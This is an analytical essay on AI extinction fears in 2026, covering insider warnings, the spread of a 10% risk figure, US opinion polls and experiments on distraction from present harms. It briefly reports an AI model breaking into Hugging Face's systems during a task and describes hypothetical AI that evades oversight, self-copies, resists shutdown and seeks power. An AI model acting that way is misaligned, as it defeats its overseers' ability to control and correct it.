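The oldest way to describe the danger is as a machine that becomes conscious. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) explains the fear that AI will escape human control and kill everyone with the aside "Think SkyNet or HAL 9000". Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films, attacks humanity after becoming self-aware, and HAL is the murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Shendruk is a sceptic and is partly joking, but a reader who knows the films could easily conclude from this convenient shorthand that the danger begins when a machine becomes conscious.

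Ordinary grammar might encourage the same idea. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of research on seeing human qualities in machines, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out that the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" casts ChatGPT as a speaker. Readers may then assume that it means what it says. The researchers use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the wider tendency to perceive a mind behind fluent sentences, much as people see faces in clouds. It takes very little to prompt this kind of perception. In a classic experiment, people watched triangles and circles move about a screen and saw a chase, a fight and an escape.

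A headline saying that an AI "escaped" attributes only agency to it, and readers may infer that it also has feelings. This is plausible, but Freire and colleagues' work is a narrative review that doesn't count headlines, and they concede that grammar may not be a proper cause of this habit. Such verbs aren't always wrong. Freire and colleagues suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some autonomy but without human-like motives, and it's hard to describe what such a tool does without active verbs.

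The rogue agent frame does not require the machine to feel anything. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an explainer for the news site Axios, Scribner (2026) describes an AI that evades oversight, copies itself and resists shutdown. Safety researchers make a similar argument. Scribner adds that experts generally agree today's chatbots aren't plotting to end the world.

The word "rogue" can mislead because it suggests that an AI has turned against the people it serves. Infostart's Hungarian article *Az emberiség jövőjét teszik kockára az AI vezető fejlesztői* (2026) said that a model had escaped onto the internet, but also that it broke into Hugging Face's systems while working on a task it had been given. Some security specialists prefer a plainer description. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a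 familiar fight*, that the incidents so far "have generally been security incidents". He admits that alignment looks much harder to work on than his own field and won't predict the future. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, is less reassuring and says that thousands of agents working together will at some point find a way in. Neither description is false, but calling the incidents break-ins suggests improving security, while calling the agent rogue suggests changing it or not building it.

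### The insiders' warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of racing to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...".

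Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within 90 minutes that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. VandeHei and Allen reported the exchange on Axios the next morning in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). On Thursday, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) listed nine current or former laboratory staff who had spoken up within 72 hours. Coxon was still giving television interviews nine days after resigning, including PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026).

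Zeteo lists 40.2 million views for Hubinger's post with the percentage and 24.1 million for Coxon's sentence about the end of the decade. A view means only that X displayed the post to somebody.

Geoffrey Hinton said on the BBC's *Newsnight* on Wednesday that a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction was a reasonable estimate. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, had just joined the board of the foundation that oversees the company. Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns* quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment, and says most people could then die.

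*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) makes the warnings sound like one shared claim. Christiano's was narrower in some ways. In the statement Mint quotes, he gave a condition but no percentage, spoke of most people rather than all, and didn't repeat Coxon's criticism of particular companies. He also gave a mechanism, which is rare in viral posts, and it doesn't depend on AI becoming conscious. He argues that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for results, could motivate agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they are doing.

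Much of the force of these warnings comes from who gave them. VandeHei and Allen call the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", but think it would be reckless to ignore people who see models before the public does. In *How useful is the information you get*, Buck and Anders compare a job inside an AI company to a crystal ball, and Buck's median guess is that the job is as useful as seeing about two and a half months ahead. If that guess is roughly right, insiders have a real advantage in describing the next model but not much of one in predicting the next ten years.

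Employees who agree with Coxon have more reason to say so in public than those who think he is exaggerating. Nine frightened people speaking out in 72 hours is therefore good evidence that the fear exists inside the companies, but poor evidence of how common it is.

A series of video interviews published later that month by the non-profit Palisade Research has the same problem. Palisade recorded 22 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and at first released 12 interviews. According to the Czech technology site Smartmania, Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, and that safety teams are over-represented. Only one of the 12 had worked at Anthropic. Palisade also says it broadly agrees with Coxon, and its *Help keep AI under human control* describes how it helps public communicators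 explain AI risks. The interviews are best read as individual testimony. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, but the series does not show that the typical AI researcher does.

### Are the warnings marketing?

People most often dismiss such warnings as marketing. VandeHei and Allen report that critics say Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate their products' power to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour today's leading companies. This suspicion has become routine in newsrooms. A journalist interviewed by Zershaaneh Qureshi says that when she writes about what AI can do, her editors almost always ask whether it is just marketing. She thinks the suspicion is becoming a bias of its own.

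The marketing theory is a weak account of what the individuals believe. Coxon gave up his job and attacked his employers by name. Hall remarks that no public relations team would have approved Hubinger's reply. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues are scared and not doing "galaxy brained marketing". Zeteo's writers wonder whether he will feel the same once Anthropic's planned share sale brings in billions, which is a fair question, since he hasn't given up any equity yet. The fear is also much older than the products. Turing expressed it in 1951, when he had nothing to sell, and Down To Earth's *We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans* traces the recent debate to Bostrom's 2014 book.

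Anthropic also plans to warn investors in that share sale that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers say companies rush self-improving systems, ignoring potentially disastrous risks* (2026). The warning is less significant than it seems, because companies list a wide range of possible dangers in such documents, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits.

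A better argument that the companies are insincere is that they keep building AI. Down To Earth gives three reasons why someone might believe in the danger and carry on: the benefits may be worth the risk, researchers may need dangerous systems to learn how to make them safe, and a company that stops may let a less careful rival take the lead. Neel Nanda of DeepMind told Palisade he would leave if he didn't think his work reduced the risk. Someone who sincerely fears AI could therefore keep building it, though these reasons are also convenient for people with well-paid jobs. Irving accepts the danger but rejects the companies' excuse, telling Reuters that they overstate how much slowing down depends on everyone agreeing to it.

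A company may profit from the alarm even if all its employees are sincere. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* reports that Mary Phuong of DeepMind said people should certainly distrust her because a laboratory pays her. Her advice is a sensible reason to look for independent evidence, but not to assume the opposite of what she says.

### How 10% came to look like a statistic

Hubinger's figure spread within hours. Infostart reported it in Hungarian on 9 September, and a *Wall Street Journal* explainer, which Mint reprinted as *How would AI actually kill us all?*, repeated it that week. Other people also gave figures of about 10%, but for other things.

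| Who | Figure | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is reasonable | Human extinction | No date reported |
| Neel Nanda | At least 10% | Human extinction | No date reported |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome | No date reported |

In AI Impacts' latest survey of researchers, the median estimate for extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment is also 10%. These matching figures are not independent estimates of the same risk. The outcomes and deadlines differ, some of these people know each other's figures, and 10% is a natural round number for anyone who means "unlikely, but much too likely". Other estimates vary widely. The highest on Scribner's list is 99.99%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Scribner gives Elon Musk's figure as about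 20%, while Shendruk gives it as 10–30%.

The figure also changed as people repeated it. Shendruk quotes Hubinger correctly but, a few lines later, restates his claim as a chance of more than 10% that AI will destroy humanity by 2030. The restatement probably mixes up Coxon's "end of the decade" with Hubinger's "next decade". If the risk were the same every year, this change would more than double it, from about 1% a year (10% over ten years) to about 2.4% a year (10% over the roughly four years to the end of 2030).

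Shendruk's main objection is that nobody measured or calculated the number, which she calls "a hunch with a percent sign". Rain forecasts draw on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash come from a century of flights, but there is no such record for extinction by AI. She quotes Narayanan and Kapoor, who write that forecasters of this risk have no special knowledge, evidence or models that make their hunches better than anyone else's. In her view, averaging many such guesses makes them no better, and the figures rely on the expert's reputation instead of data. Hinton made a similar point in August, when he gave a figure of 10–20% but told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

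She is right that the percentage is not a statistic, but her claim that experts guess no better than anyone else is less well supported. She bases it on a caution by Grace and colleagues that experts often forecast poorly, which doesn't mean they forecast no better than the public. Averaging forecasts can also cancel out individual quirks, but not errors that everyone shares.

Judgements about the probability of AI extinction are hard to avoid. According to Scribner, Yann LeCun calls any estimate a wild one, but he also says that AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, which is itself a judgement of probability. A government that does nothing about a danger makes one too, because it acts as if the chance is too small to matter. Punto Informatico argues for acting by saying that nobody would get into a lift that crashes one time in ten. The comparison is vivid but a little unfair,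 because engineers can count how often lifts crash.

Whether a rough estimate of the risk is good enough depends on what a precaution costs. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and would cut the risk of a loss worth 1,000 by a tenth. It is worth taking if the risk is above 1%, because a tenth of 1% of 1,000 is 1. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 50% should both take it, without having to settle who is right. If the precaution costs 20, it is worth taking only if the risk is above 20%. Irving's coin toss and Hubinger's "above 10%" could then lead to opposite decisions, so the lack of data matters. At a cost of 200, the precaution isn't worth taking even if the loss is otherwise certain.

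The reply is therefore strongest when the precaution places little burden on people, such as asking companies to report incidents, and weaker for something like a worldwide halt. Some people would answer that extinction is a far greater loss than 1,000 of anything. But if the loss is large enough, almost any precaution passes the test at almost any probability, so a made-up figure could justify nearly any expense.

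## What opinion polls show about fear and priorities

In the five weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, several pollsters asked Americans how dangerous they think AI is. A journalist could have reported that 33%, 63% or 73% of them fear for humanity's survival. All three figures can be accurate because they come from different questions.

The 63% comes from a poll of 2,064 US adults that the London firm Public First ran online for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, another 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Without the moderate group, the total is 37%. That group is hard to interpret, because someone who thinks extinction has a 2% chance may well call it a moderate risk, given that everyone would die.

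In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% of respondents were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* gives the number of respondents as 1,202. The question measures concern, not likelihood, and its wording is mild, so people could say they were concerned about a potential threat and still expect it not to happen.

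ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos polled 2,545 adults between 9 and 13 October about several possible consequences of AI's growth, and 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

### How far wording moves the result

YouGov tested the effect of question design in April 2023, shortly after the open letter calling for a pause. It first asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Critics pointed out that an earlier question in the poll had mentioned the letter's fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov therefore ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens. It put the pause question after the extinction question, listed AI among nine possible causes and let people answer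 that AI could not possibly end humanity. Only 10% chose that answer, and the share who were concerned was again 46%.

The order of the questions seems to have mattered little, but naming a danger may itself create some concern. In the second poll, 25% were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending the human race, and 10% were that concerned about all nine causes. Before YouGov named any cause, 43% were concerned about human extinction in general. When it named nuclear weapons, 66% were concerned about those, although extinction by nuclear weapons can't be more likely than extinction in general. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people find a detailed story more likely than the broader event that includes it. The 46% figure for AI is well above the one for aliens, so it reflects more than noise, though it doesn't measure fear alone.

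Fewer people say AI is likely to cause human extinction when the question sets a deadline. In YouGov's second poll, which set none, 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. Rethink Priorities (2023) surveyed 2,444 US adults the same month and estimated that 9% of the population thought extinction by AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within 50. The two surveys used different response scales, so the deadline may not explain the whole gap.

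Results also differ when polls ask for a number. In an earlier US survey by Rethink Priorities, the median respondent put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at about 15%, while the most common answer was about 1%. Some people may call a 15% chance "somewhat likely", especially when the event is so terrible. If so, a headline saying that people think extinction is likely overstates what they expect.

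Many people also seem to agree with whatever prediction a pollster reads out. YouGov (2025) interviewed 1,770 adults for Yahoo News between 23 and 27 October 2025. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% that it would become too advanced for humans to control. But Android Central (2025) reports that 61% in the same poll thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. If everyone answered both questions, at least 24% must have said it was likely that AI would become too advanced to control and also likely that it would never surpass human intelligence.

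These answers don't strictly contradict each other, because people can lose control of something less intelligent than they are. Someone who is unsure might also call each outcome "somewhat likely". But very few people who worry about losing control to AI argue that a less intelligent AI could take it, and it seems doubtful that a quarter of Americans had thought of that argument themselves.

The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% said humanity would likely go extinct because of AI, about half of Yahoo's 53%. The polls differ in their dates, samples and wording, and a respondent might think AI could "destroy humanity" by wrecking civilisation without killing everyone. It's hard to say how much of the gap each difference explains.

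Poll results also depend on the answers offered. In Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025), 69% of respondents were concerned about "AI dominating humans". They could answer that they were extremely, very, somewhat or not at all concerned, and the first three counted as concern. Without the 28% who were only somewhat concerned, the figure drops to 41%.

Some polls that journalists cite in stories about extinction had no question about it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. This matches Quinnipiac's figure, but serious harm could mean mass unemployment. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, which is closer to loss of control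 but well short of extinction. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed a national panel twice in 2026 and asked about neither extinction nor control. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers expected effects on jobs, privacy, education and other areas of life.

Quotation marks in the table show the pollsters' own words, and the other descriptions are paraphrases. All the samples are from the United States.

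| Poll | Dates | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | Concern that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | 2,444 adults | Likelihood of extinction by AI within 10 and 50 years | 9% and 22% moderately likely or more |
| Verasight | 30 July–4 August 2025 | 1,509 adults | Concern about "AI dominating humans" | 69% at least somewhat concerned |
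| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 adults | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February–20 March 2026 | 1,330 adults | AI's impact on the US over ten years | 42% negative |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Likelihood that humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July 2026 | 1,320 adults | AI's impact on the US over ten years | 39% negative |
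| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Risk that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September 2026 | 1,277 adults | Worry that AI companies do too little to prevent serious harm | 73% worried |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026 | 1,202 adults | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
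| ABC/Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 adults | Risk of human extinction due to AI's growth | 33% high risk |

Only repeated questions can show a trend, so the swings in the last column don't show that fear has soared and collapsed several times. YouGov (2025) has asked several times about AI ending the human race, and the share of people who were concerned was 46% in April 2023, 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June 2025. Concern fell and then partly recovered, rather than growing steadily.

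The warnings of September 2026 hardly changed people's general view of AI. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Reuters/Ipsos found that the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, a change within the poll's margin of error. Neither question was about extinction, so fear of it could still have risen.

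### Belief without priority

In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues, while 27% thought extinction likely.

Voters who think AI will probably end humanity seem hardly more likely than other voters to treat it as a political priority. Jain reports that exactly a quarter of voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two priorities. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two, or roughly one in 13 of those who expected extinction. The same figures imply about one in 18 among all other voters, and rounding alone could account for the difference.

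AI also gets low figures on other questions that make people choose. Rethink Priorities asked Americans in 2023 to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction, and an estimated 4% picked AI, compared with 42% for nuclear war. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let 1,128 adult citizens choose up to three causes in August 2025, and 16% included "robots / artificial intelligence". Nuclear war got 55%, climate change 34%, a pandemic 26% and an asteroid 22%. Limiting the number of choices removes a lot of polite agreement. Only 2% chose an alien invasion, whereas 25% had expressed concern about one in 2023.

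The results are similar when people name the dangers themselves. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 9% of the public would mention AI, far behind climate change at 58% and nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction at 42%. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, had earlier used the same approach and found about 7% in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands. The British and Dutch results are limited evidence, but they suggest that the low ranking isn't peculiar to Americans.

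People also seem to worry little about extinction from day to day. Rethink Priorities estimated in April 2023 that 72% of US adults worried only a little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects. Its poll on the extinction statement soon afterwards gave a similar figure. Both polls are more than three years old, and daily worry may have risen since.

#### Why so few people prioritise it

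The simplest explanation for the gap is that many people don't hold the belief firmly and form it when a pollster asks. This fits the British survey, in which about 17% chose AI when YouGov offered them a list, nearly twice the share who thought of it unprompted. People choosing from the list also picked fewer causes on average, which should have lowered AI's share. But people's general opinions about AI are somewhat stable. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both waves of its survey, and their answers about AI's impact on the country correlated at 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. It is harder to tell whether beliefs about extinction are equally stable.

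Embarrassment could also explain why few people mention AI until they see it on an official list. Rethink Priorities looked for this by asking Americans to guess what share of the population would call extinction by AI within ten years at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18%, twice the 9% who said so themselves. Some respondents may have been hiding their own view, or they may just be bad at guessing what others think.

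Jain and his colleagues think the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives. The best evidence for this is about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Between Annenberg's two survey waves, which were months apart, opposition to a new data centre in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61%, while expectations of AI's overall impact barely changed.

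Rethink Priorities' data show a similar pattern. People who expected AI to do more harm than good overall were much more likely to worry about it, while expecting extinction within 50 years was less strongly linked to worry. Losing a job is easier to picture than the end of humanity, and people can do something about it, such as retraining. However, a general expectation of harm may include fear of extinction, so the two measures may not be fully separate.

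The low ranking is also partly due to how the question was asked. Voters who are asked to name their top two issues have to leave out all the others, and someone who can't pay the rent may reasonably put the cost of living first even if they are frightened of AI. The phrase "don't care" in the headline of Jain's article is therefore too strong.

SmarterArticles also treats people's behaviour as a puzzle, since 85% of chatbot users in the Yahoo poll found chatbots at least somewhat helpful. But using AI is poor evidence that somebody doesn't fear it. One person who stops using a chatbot loses a useful tool and doesn't noticeably lower the risk. People who fear climate change drive to work for similar reasons.

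Shallow belief and remoteness from daily life are the best-supported explanations, and they probably reinforce each other. If so, public concern could rise quickly once people saw something happen. The Argument ran its poll before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and before the September warnings. By 20 September, 69% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, so the 6% figure may already be out of date.

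### What people are afraid of

Americans worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Respondents had to choose, and many probably worry about both, so more than a third may worry about agents.

In the ABC poll, fewer people saw a high risk of extinction than of any other harm the report lists. The largest share, 73%, saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, while 65% saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing and 54% of greater economic inequality. The most interesting result for a debate about control is that 62%, nearly twice the share for extinction, saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. This is close to what researchers call passive loss of control.

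Annenberg's respondents were most pessimistic about privacy and data security, where 69% expected AI to have a negative effect over the next ten years. Children's safety online followed at 61% and jobs at 58%. Medical research was the clear exception, with 57% expecting a positive effect and 16% a negative one.

Fears about AI entered the top ten in Chapman University's annual survey of American fears for the first time in data from spring 2026, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). Fear of AI harming the political process ranked third, and fear of it harming the economy ranked seventh. Corrupt government officials were again the top fear. AI can therefore rank high among people's fears and very low among their political priorities in the same year.

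Public concern about control might be broader than the figures on extinction suggest. The Bulgarian article *Според повечето американци изкуственият интелект се развива твърде бързо* reports on an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important that the US government make sure AI stays under human control. However, respondents could say this without having to give anything up, and hardly anyone would call human control unimportant.

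The same article quotes a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota whose main worry is losing his job to driverless trucks. He then mentions *Terminator*, in which, as he remembers it, the robots came back and killed humanity, and says people immediately make the connection. He is only one man, but he went from worrying about his job to a film about extinction in a few sentences. A poll that made him choose between the two fears would not show how easily people hold both.

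Younger people worry more about AI ending humanity. In YouGov's second 2023 poll, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about this, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over. Party differences vary by poll. In Politico's, 17% of Republicans and 17% of Democrats thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. In ABC's, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans chose the answer "high risk".

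Polls give mixed evidence on whether using AI makes people calmer about it. In 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. By 2026, heavy users seemed more relaxed. Chapman found that they worried less about AI, and in Annenberg's summer wave, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 54% of non-users. The questions differ, and many more people use AI now than in 2023, so the users are a different group. Neither result supports a simple claim that fear comes from ignorance or from experience with AI.

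### Pausing, slowing and stopping

More Americans support than oppose slowing AI down, but support for a complete stop depends heavily on the alternatives offered. In its second 2023 poll, YouGov randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions of the question.

| Poll | Choice on offer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | "A six-month pause on some kinds of AI development", with no arguments | 57% support, 22% oppose |
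| YouGov, April 2023 | The same, with the open letter's warning | 61% support, 19% oppose |
| YouGov, April 2023 | The same, with the warning and the critics' reply | 60% support, 20% oppose |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | A pause on some kinds of AI research, with views from both sides and a neutral option | 51% support, 25% oppose, 20% neutral |
| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | Pausing AI development or continuing it | 48% pause, 31% continue |
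| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Four options for the pace of development | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

Adding arguments to YouGov's question changed the result by only a few points. The version with the letter's warning got 69% in YouGov's first, larger poll and 61% in the second. The polls also differed in the questions asked beforehand, the sample and the timing, which together seem to have affected the result more than the critics' arguments did.

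When Quinnipiac included slowing AI down as an option, less than a third of respondents chose to stop it. CBS also found that Americans want to slow development rather than stop it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% called a slowdown a good thing, 13% called it a bad thing, and the rest were unsure or didn't answer. Many people who support a "pause" when it's the only option offered may therefore want something milder.

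The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the pause letter, reports that just under two-thirds of Americans support an immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe. A campaign group's sponsorship doesn't by itself make a poll wrong, but the condition "until safety is proven" makes a pause easier to support, because few people want to appear to favour AI that hasn't been proven safe.

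Support for regulation is stronger still. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and Reuters/Ipsos found that 73% thought safe development mattered more than staying ahead of other countries, against 23% who put staying ahead first. Both questions at least include a trade-off, though not one that respondents would notice in their own lives. The 86% is much higher than any of the shares who think extinction is likely. Many people evidently want safety rules for other reasons, so support for regulation is poor evidence that people expect extinction.

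### Beliefs about conscious AI

In 2023, about one in five US adults surveyed believed that some AI system was already sentient, meaning able to have experiences such as pleasure and pain. The median forecast was that sentient AI would arrive within five years. These figures come from the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, run by the Sentience Institute, a non-profit research group.

For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked 838 US adults for probabilities instead. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by 2024, 30% by 2034 and 60% by 2100. These estimates were fairly close to those of AI researchers. The two surveys are compatible, because a fifth of people can be sure that conscious AI exists while the typical person doubts it.

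In the 2023 AIMS survey, 69% of respondents supported a ban on developing sentient AI, and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. People could oppose sentient AI because they see consciousness as a step towards losing control, because the AI might suffer, or because they think humans shouldn't make minds. Separate totals also can't show whether the people who think AI is conscious are the same ones who fear losing control of it. That requires comparing each respondent's answers to both questions, and even then a third factor, such as watching a lot of science fiction, could explain the link.

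In a 2023 Rethink Priorities poll, 67% of respondents thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people. This belief was less closely linked to worry than the expectation that AI would cause extinction or general harm. Women were more doubtful than men that AI would surpass human intelligence, but more supportive of a pause. Many people apparently want AI slowed down even if they don't expect it to surpass them.

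Two polls from 2023 hint that people are more pessimistic about AI when it is described as thinking. In January, Monmouth University asked 805 Americans about AI, which it described as "computers that can think for themselves". Only 9% expected more good than harm from it, while 41% expected more harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities offered similar but more finely graded answers and did not use that description. It estimated that 48% expected more good and 31% more harm. Rethink Priorities suggests that Monmouth's description may have made people imagine hostile machines with goals of their own. The polls also differed in their timing, samples and answer scales, so a fair test would give each description to a random half of one sample.

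## Experiments on whether talk of extinction lowers concern about present harms

The polls show that people can fear extinction and job losses at the same time, but a poll can't show whether hearing about extinction makes people care less about other problems. People who read a lot about extinction may have differed from others to begin with. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning what people read.

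The individual version of the distraction hypothesis is plausible enough to test. Some psychologists think people have a "finite pool of worry", in which case a new fear would take attention away from older ones. In April 2025, Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, published three experiments in *PNAS* that tested the hypothesis on a total of 10,800 participants.

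### Five headlines and a questionnaire

Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read about immediate risks such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

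The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody was in more than one study. Study 1 began on 1 February 2024 with 3,000 Americans. Study 2 followed on 21 May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 on 13 June with 4,800 Americans.

In Study 1, participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various problems. Hoes and Gilardi call this measure capability, but they later suspected it mixed up how likely a problem is with how bad it would be. In Study 2 they therefore asked separately about likelihood (whether the outcome would occur within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did). Study 3 used all three measures.

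Participants in Study 3 rated immediate risks well above existential ones for capability and likelihood. They rated the impact of both about the same, even though a catastrophe for humanity should have a far greater impact than biased software. Some participants may have rated how seriously they take each subject instead of its impact, which would make the impact scores the hardest of the three to interpret.

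### What the extinction headlines changed

The table shows the average effect of the extinction headlines on each rating. For immediate risks, the distraction hypothesis predicts a minus sign.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
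| Capability, immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

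A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data. Even if all of them were false, about three would have p-values below 0.05 by chance. The adjusted p-values correct for the number of hypotheses tested.

Six of the seven effects on immediate risks are positive. The exception is a fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact in Study 2. Its p-value was close to zero before the correction and 0.051 after it, just above the usual limit of 0.05. That alone would be a poor reason to dismiss the result, because 0.051 is hardly weaker evidence than 0.049. A better reason is that perceived impact rose slightly in Study 3, which used the same question with a larger sample.

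A plausible explanation for the fall is that someone who has just read about the end of humanity may find an unfairly rejected job application minor by comparison, while still thinking that such rejections happen. Consistent with this, the perceived impact of immediate risks fell in Study 2 while their perceived likelihood rose, though the rise could easily be chance.

It isn't clear why the fall didn't recur in Study 3. The two results differ by about half a point, which chance doesn't easily explain. Two differences between the studies might matter, though neither obviously explains the gap. Half of Study 2's participants were British, and each participant rated only one randomly chosen statement about immediate risks. In Study 3, all participants were American and rated every statement.

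### Why this doesn't prove that the effect is zero

Hoes and Gilardi reasonably reject a consistent distraction effect, because the one result that suggested it didn't recur and the others suggested the opposite or showed no clear effect. But the claim in their title that existential risk narratives "do not distract" goes further than the data, because failing to find an effect doesn't show that there is none, especially when the effect might be small.

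A rough estimate from the published figures puts the change in perceived impact in Study 3 anywhere from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4 on the ten-point scale. Averaging Studies 2 and 3 gives a fall of about 0.15 points. A large distraction effect therefore looks unlikely, but a slight one on this measure remains possible.

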